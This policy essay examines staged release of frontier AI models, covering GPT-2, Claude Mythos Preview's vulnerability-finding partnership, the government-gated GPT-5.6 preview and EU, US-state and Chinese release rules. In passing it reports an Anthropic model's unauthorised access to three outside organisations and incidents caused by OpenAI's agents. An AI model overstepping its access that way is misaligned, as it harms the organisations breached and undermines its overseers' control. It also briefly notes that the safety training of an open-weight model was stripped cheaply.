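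After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and it did not restart one large run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. It now also requires models in Astra's class to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. OpenAI sets the pass mark and judges the result, but it runs the evaluation at the right time. A government could ask to see the results then, months before a testing window tied to release would open.

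## Giving selected users access first

Staged access, which gives a small group a model before everyone else, is most useful when the model is good at hacking. The companies that maintain browsers, operating systems and payment networks can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems while most criminals don't have access to it.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a guide for AI developers, argues that keeping such a model from everyone is dangerous too. Attackers may steal a similar model, build one or use an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, while defenders have only weaker tools. The guide recommends promoting wide access to low-risk abilities, controlling who gets riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous to all but a few defenders. It would choose those defenders by how much the rest of society depends on them and whether they can use the model securely.

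Limited use also shows a developer how its model and safeguards behave in real work. But because the developer picks partners who are unlikely to misuse the model, it learns more about whether the safeguards obstruct honest users than whether they stop criminals. It still needs to hire people to try to break the safeguards.

If something goes wrong, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off one partner or all of them. In June 2026, Anthropic quickly took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after an export-control order. Cutting off fifty organisations is far less disruptive than cutting off millions of customers.

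### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing, so it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions later that year, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited only how capable the public model was.

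Four research organisations studied the full GPT-2 model before its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest one. A centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this did not change OpenAI's release plan. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

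In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the latest version could still change its plans. It didn't specify which findings or how much misuse, so nobody outside the company could tell what would have stopped the final release.

The delay also depended on other people choosing not to publish their own copies of the model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Many machine-learning researchers dismissed the delay as a way to create hype, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it.

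The release of GPT-2 showed that a company could hold back a model for nine months without a law requiring it to, and get useful research done in the meantime. It is weak evidence that staged release prevents harm, because GPT-2 might have done little harm even if OpenAI had published everything in February.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same abilities soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

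Anthropic named eleven partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, whose software volunteers often write.

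One early find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers of both programs have since fixed the flaws.

By 22 May, the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's result is the best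 evidence that early access improves security, because its engineers fixed the flaws they found.

Anthropic had less success with open-source software, which it scanned itself. By 22 May, it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic also publishes running totals for flaws of every severity. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

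| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. In those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms, and because it can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. The totals cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

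Outside experts doubted Anthropic's account of the project. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though it had been the first to complete the British institute's simulated network attacks.

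Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public list of findings almost five months after the launch. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The list showed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he based his counts on Anthropic's published records and agreed that AI is valuable for finding flaws.

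Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it, and a growing list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief. Partners who own their code can act at once, but volunteers who maintain open-source projects often can't, so they need money and engineers as well as access to the model.

### How Anthropic widened access

Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more companies access, bringing the total to roughly 120 organisations. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House told the company it disagreed, citing concerns about security and computing capacity. The Decoder reports that officials feared more users could limit the government's own access to the model. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" (quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)).

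On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a rough standard for choosing partners, which is that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and every new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

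In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for the general release of a model with Mythos's abilities. One week later it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Neither that announcement nor the May update had specified a test the safeguards would have to pass, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge what had changed.

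Anthropic restricted later Mythos models to vetted organisations. In October it reorganised access to its models' most advanced hacking abilities into three tiers, which security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into the tier called Specialized Access.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic had itself chosen to limit access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected to release it in stages, but had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

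Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, made the request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said they intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. This was the first time the American government had asked a developer to restrict a model before its launch. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Although OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, contacted Altman to make sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

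OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which is milder than the wording in Altman's memo. The company wanted to learn whether its safeguards limited misuse and still let legitimate users work efficiently. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself.

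OpenAI publicly objected to the arrangement while complying with it. It wrote that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It had agreed because it thought this was the best way to get to a wider release within weeks.

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for a broad launch, and the launch followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed this description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies.

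If the official was right, OpenAI could have launched to everyone on 26 June. Its actions suggest that it didn't think it could, or at least that it thought ignoring the request would be worse than a thirteen-day delay.

### What an agreement on stages has to fix

A developer and a government can avoid much of this confusion by settling four points before the first partner gets access:

- who picks the partners;
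- what the developer and government measure at each stage;
- what result opens the next stage;
- what happens if nobody decides in time.

Neither 2026 release had a complete public answer.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picked | Anthropic, but the White House opposed its first expansion plan | The government approved each customer, according to Altman |
| What they measured | Mainly flaws found and patched | Misuse, obstruction of honest work, and CAISI's additional tests |
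| What opened the next stage | "Far stronger" safeguards, with no stated test | No concerns from further testing, with no stated pass mark |
| If no decision came | Access stayed limited | No stated rule |

The length of a stage should depend on its purpose. Anthropic reported that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw that Mythos Preview had found. By convention, security researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. A flaw that a partner finds on the first day would therefore need about

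14 + 45 = 59 days

before most users could be expected to have the repair. Mythos partners had 63 days between the April announcement and the launch of Fable 5, and some had begun several weeks earlier. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. That was long enough to discover faulty filters, but too short for partners to do much to protect everyone else.

The two parties could agree to open the next stage only when hired attackers fail to get prohibited help from the version meant for release, the filters wrongly block no more than 2% of partners' legitimate requests, and partners have patched at least 80% of the critical flaws they found in their own products. These numbers are only examples, and a government might reasonably drop the last condition because a slow partner could hold up everyone. But if the parties had agreed on any numbers, OpenAI and its customers would have known what they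 were waiting for.

A missed deadline is easier to handle when a model is released in stages. If officials don't respond by the agreed date, the developer could expand access from 20 companies to 200, for example, instead of launching to everyone or waiting indefinitely. To block even this expansion, officials would have to give a written reason and a new date.

### Favouritism and commercial advantage

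Any list of trusted partners favours those on it, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the status can be worth money. The commentary also asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what those excluded can do about it. Executive Order 14409 leaves these questions open.

A bank with early access to a model can find flaws in its own systems before its competitors find theirs. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), summarising Reuters, describes global banks competing to get Mythos. At the time, Anthropic had confirmed access for only JPMorgan, though four other large American banks reportedly had it too.

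The usual argument for giving large companies access first is that they maintain software everyone uses. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, small firms and even Microsoft's competitors benefit. This argument is strong for software suppliers but much weaker for a particular bank, whose repairs mostly protect its own customers. Developers can reduce the commercial advantage of early access by letting partners use the model only for security work and by admitting every organisation that meets a published standard.

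Letting the government choose who gets access would not necessarily be fairer. American agencies were already using Mythos when officials opposed expanding access to it, so by The Decoder's account the government was judging other applicants while trying to protect its own supply. Toh and Jain would have an independent evaluation body define the tiers instead. Anthropic has similarly suggested that a third-party organisation bringing together companies and public bodies could run this kind of security work in the long term. Such a body would still need to hear appeals quickly, because reversing a refusal after three months would be too late to help the applicant.

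### Small firms and foreign allies

*Asymmetry by Design* recognises that some of the organisations most in need of help, such as small hospitals and local utilities, are among the least able to use a powerful hacking model safely. If a developer admits only organisations with excellent security, it leaves out many of the most likely victims. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need the most advanced tools.

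Not every user needs direct access to the model. The guide suggests that a government or developer could keep tight control of a very capable model, use it to run simulated attacks for others, and share the results with them. Developers can also offer weaker tools more widely. Within three weeks of launching Claude Security, a code-scanning product for businesses, Anthropic reported that customers had used a generally available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Both methods help a small hospital only if it has someone to fix the flaws.

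In April, European authorities had almost no visibility into Mythos, while Britain was already running its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Central Bank called euro-area banks together after learning that the model had found flaws in financial software that many of them used, The Next Web reports. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing.

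The same flawed software often runs in Ohio and in Germany, so leaving out German defenders does not confine the danger to Germany. An American official might still object that each additional partner adds a risk of leaks, and that Washington has less power to investigate a leak abroad. A developer could at least send allied agencies the findings that affect their systems, without giving them the model. RUSI warns that exclusion could also push countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Neither Washington nor an American developer could stage the release of those models.

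### What rivals gain from the delay

A developer that limits access to its model leaves customers for its competitors. While Anthropic was under pressure to give European institutions access to Mythos, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to one of its models, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. The offer was good for OpenAI's business, and OpenAI's George Osborne, a former British chancellor, presented it as a way to help Europe defend its institutions and utilities.

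The head start for defenders can also be short. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, says restraint only holds until open models catch up. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Later that month, 80 days after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, using about a third of the output tokens.

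This is a good reason to keep stages short and prepare for them, but not to abandon them. If dangerous abilities will spread within a few months anyway, defenders have even more need to use those months to make repairs. The government can reduce the developer's loss by asking every company whose model reaches the same level to follow the same stages. It did treat GPT-5.6 as comparable to Mythos, but it had no published threshold to show that the treatment was equal.

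### Why open-weight models are different

Publishing a model's weights is the final stage of release. After that, the developer can't restrict access to the model or update the safeguards on copies people have downloaded. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Anyone can then redistribute the altered model, and the developer may never know it exists.

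The GPT-2 method, in which a developer publishes larger versions one at a time, gives the public a chance to notice problems early, but the developer cannot recall a version once it is published. If users had started to misuse the 774-million-parameter version in September 2019, OpenAI could have held back the largest version, but those users would still have had the one they were misusing.

A developer can also let partners use the model on its servers before publishing the weights. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

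Giving the weights themselves to trusted partners is riskier still. If each of n partners independently has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 18% for 20 partners, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. Partners who use a hosted model never hold the weights, so Anthropic could expand from about 50 organisations to about 200 without multiplying the number of copies a thief might steal. For a model that will end up open, defenders therefore get their head start only if the developer keeps the weights on its own servers until they have made their repairs.

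## Release rules in European, American state and Chinese law

Lawmakers can spare developers an open-ended wait like the thirteen-day GPT-5.6 preview by setting release criteria before a model is finished. The European Union, several American states and China have all passed laws on what must happen before or at a model's release, but the laws differ on who writes the criteria.

| | Who writes the criterion | Who applies it | What happens if a model fails |
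|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer, following a method in a code of practice | The developer, with checks by the EU AI Office | The developer must hold the model back or reduce the risk; the Office can fine it or demand a recall |
| California | The developer | The developer | The state can fine the developer for breaking its own framework |
| China | A government-backed standards committee | The company, then the internet regulator | The company may not offer the service to the public |

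### How Europe's code of practice came about

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the European market or society. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Act doesn't specify what test result would be good enough.

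The voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how to carry out these duties. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company can show it complies with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must prove compliance in some other way. However, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

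Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for its safety chapter. The chairs and vice-chairs said in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier.

Companies influenced the code but didn't write it. More than 1,000 participants, including AI developers, academics and campaign groups, contributed to the process. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

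Changes during the drafting left developers with more discretion. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, the specific measures that would have let others judge whether a company was keeping each promise. The drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version and made the reporting duties more precise instead.

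The other change concerned outside evaluators. Companies objected that requiring them went beyond the Act, while Bengio insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation, but CSIS notes that a developer can skip it if the model is equivalent to an older, safe model or if the developer cannot find suitable experts. The first exception should rarely apply to a frontier model, because the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

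The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. The list includes no major Chinese developer, though the Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe.

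### From notification to model report

The Act sets one deadline for developers, and the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets several more.

| Step | Deadline | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after the model crosses 10²⁵ operations, or after the developer learns that it will | None, but the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk |
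| Complete a safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before launch | None |
| Give the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after completing it | None |
| Give the AI Office a report on the model | By launch | Up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Update the report | At least every six months for a company's most capable models | No update if the model's abilities haven't changed, a more capable model will launch within a month, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed |

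Notification can come months before launch. The developer must then explain in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk, it defines tiers based mainly on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next tier.

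The code requires companies to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and manipulation of large groups or powerful people. Each company sets its own risk tiers and must justify them. For hacking, one company might set its first tier at breaking into a test network in 20% of attempts and its second at 50%, while another might set its second at 80%. Companies must also add a safety margin for errors in the test and for safeguards that might fail, so the first company might treat a score of 40% as having reached its second tier.

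A signatory promises to continue with a model's development, release or use only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. It must also improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. In 2025, many company frameworks lacked a release condition like this, with a required response if it isn't met. Because the condition also covers development and use, a company can't satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model for its own staff.

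The model report records the decision, the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and what could make those reasons wrong. It also includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, and the public gets at most a summary.

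The code does not give the AI Office a review window. A company that launched a model on Monday 1 June could deliver the full report on 22 June. By then, the model would have been public for longer than the GPT-5.6 preview lasted. The interim report must give the company's reasons for releasing the model, but it can omit most of the test results. European officials therefore learn a lot about a model but cannot check the evidence before its release unless they use their separate power to demand access.

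The rules are stricter for later changes. If a developer deliberately alters a model enough to undermine the original case for its safety, the developer must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and ask it to restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical talks and may use its new powers if those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

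The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them. The requests covered safety, security and copyright.

After OpenAI's agents caused several incidents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

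In October, Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and model monitoring. According to Euronews, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

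Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the OpenAI model was unreleased, while most of the Act's duties concern models that a company puts on the European market. But signatories of the code agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

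None of these accounts describes a fine or a recall, which is unsurprising after two or three months. The requests show that officials will ask for more than a company offers, though they may struggle to assess the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that Europe have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

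### What California requires at release

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models were over the compute threshold, according to CSIS.

Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the law defines such a risk as one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that describes the model, summarises the risk assessment and discloses whether outside evaluators took part.

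The company must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the company is following its framework.

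The developer sets its own tests, thresholds, safeguards and level of acceptable risk, so it can release a model that its own report describes as dangerous, unless doing so breaks a promise in its framework. California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a failure to follow its framework. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as such a failure.

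A company therefore takes a legal risk when it makes its framework more precise. If it promises not to release a model that breaks into a test network in half of its attempts, a prosecutor can compare the test result with the promise. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards for "severe" risks, the prosecutor first has to argue about what those words mean, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer promise. The fine is also small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while Europe's 3% would be $600 million.

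*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) defends the law's general approach. It describes an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious danger. In response, California trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies verify their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier bill.

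The Carnegie paper finds that much still depends on how California implements the law. The state has to decide which companies are covered, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports need attention first. The paper concludes that the state needs better capacity to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of its authors have since joined organisations with a stake in these decisions, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

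So far, California has done more to establish trust than to verify compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves the attorney general dependent on the press, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the bill's history supports its objection. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, they also removed the attorney general's power to update the law's definitions. The state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.

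### Why the release bans fell

California nearly enacted a much stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, which passed the legislature in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, including mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban on release when legislators passed it in June 2025.

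Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, including its ban, in September 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that removed its ban and made it similar to SB 53. The act requires large developers to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, but it gives the state no power to judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

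Newsom argued that SB 1047 could create "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Other critics feared that its fixed compute threshold would become outdated, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

These are good objections to the bill's scope, but legislators could have addressed them by keeping the ban and letting an agency change which models it covered. SB 53 instead dropped the ban, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and added a revenue test that excludes even more developers.

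Industry opposition explains more. CSIS finds that the state bills with the heaviest requirements failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying also weakened SB 53. New York faced federal pressure as well. In December 2025, the month Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A law close to California's gave the task force less to challenge and companies fewer differences between the two states to object to.

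The companies had one strong argument, which was that a ban on "unreasonable risk" doesn't specify how much risk is allowed. A developer could have tested a model carefully, released it and learned only from a later court case that the risk had been unreasonable. Courts apply similar standards to carmakers and doctors, but they can draw on decades of cases and accepted professional practice. A judge deciding how much hacking ability is unreasonable would have had almost no cases or accepted practice to draw on. The ban would have been easier to defend if an expert agency had published a test that developers could pass to meet the standard.

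Illinois has since gone further than California and New York. It enacted a frontier AI law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), and CSIS notes that the law requires outside evaluation. In California, Newsom signed an executive order in September 2026 asking officials for recommendations on measures including independent verification and kill switches. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that the state had then proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. On 17 November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) noted that no California law set a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release.

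### China's assessment before launch

China has a pre-release standard, but for a different purpose. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and a government filing before it launches a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

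The company tests the service itself or hires an assessor. It then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, along with material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Provincial officials review the application, and the national office makes the final decision. If officials find a problem, the company has to fix it and reapply. If it launches without a filing, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. This is formally a filing, but it works much like licensing because a company cannot lawfully launch without one. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

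The pass marks appear in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. A technical committee, TC260, drafted it. The committee works under the regulator's guidance, and its members include companies and research institutes. TC260 had published the main numbers in a February 2024 document.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
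| Training data, by keyword or automatic classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions, from a set of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a set of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a set of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

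These samples are large enough to give fairly clear results. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time would pass the general test about 99 times in 100, while one that does so 88% of the time would pass only about three times in 100. Companies also know before training what score they need. But each company writes its own questions, so it can pass by choosing easy ones unless officials test the model with different questions.

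An answer is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image or promoting separatism, though this group also includes terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern business misconduct and seven concern people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine.

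The company must write at least 50 questions for each of the 17 kinds of risk in the first two groups, and at least 20 for each of the others. Of these 1,130 compulsory questions, 400 (35%) fall under socialist values. The questions that a model should refuse also come from the first two groups. But the questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question.

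None of the 31 kinds of risk specifically covers help with biological weapons, hacking or a model's escape from human control. In its 2024 document, the committee asked companies to pay attention to such dangers but set no test for them. Adding a few questions would not solve the problem. If 20 of the 2,000 general questions concerned biological weapons, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and a model that helped with all ten would lose only one percentage point. A 90% average is a reasonable way to limit common faults, but a danger that could kill thousands of people needs its own pass mark.

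China's assessment also applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it gives little protection to people elsewhere who face attacks by users of a downloaded Chinese model. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, conclude that the Chinese, European and American systems each reflect their own politics and culture. The Chinese assessment is an especially clear example, because China sets its most exact numerical standards for the content its government most wants to control.

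### Exact numbers and general duties

Developers know what to aim for when a criterion is precise, but the criterion can measure the wrong thing for years. China's main pass marks did not change between February 2024 and November 2025, when the national standard took effect. They still apply to a model's answers to questions, although an agent can do harm by breaking into a computer without writing anything forbidden.

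General duties last longer than prescriptive rules. Europe's code requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art", so a company can't keep relying on a benchmark that is no longer useful. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right way to start regulating a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. But under a general duty each developer sets its own risk threshold, so two companies can both comply while accepting very different risks.

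How quickly an outdated number in a release rule can be updated depends on who has the power to change it. California's legislature must pass a new law to change the scope of SB 53, while European officials can adjust the scope of the EU AI Act without new legislation. A standards committee can revise a test even faster, though China's took more than a year to turn its first document into a national standard.

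Lawmakers could keep the general duty in the statute and require a regulator to publish a test and a pass mark for each major danger. Each pass mark would expire after a year, or sooner if two successive models got perfect scores. A developer could propose a different test, but the regulator would have to agree to it before the developer had its own model's results.

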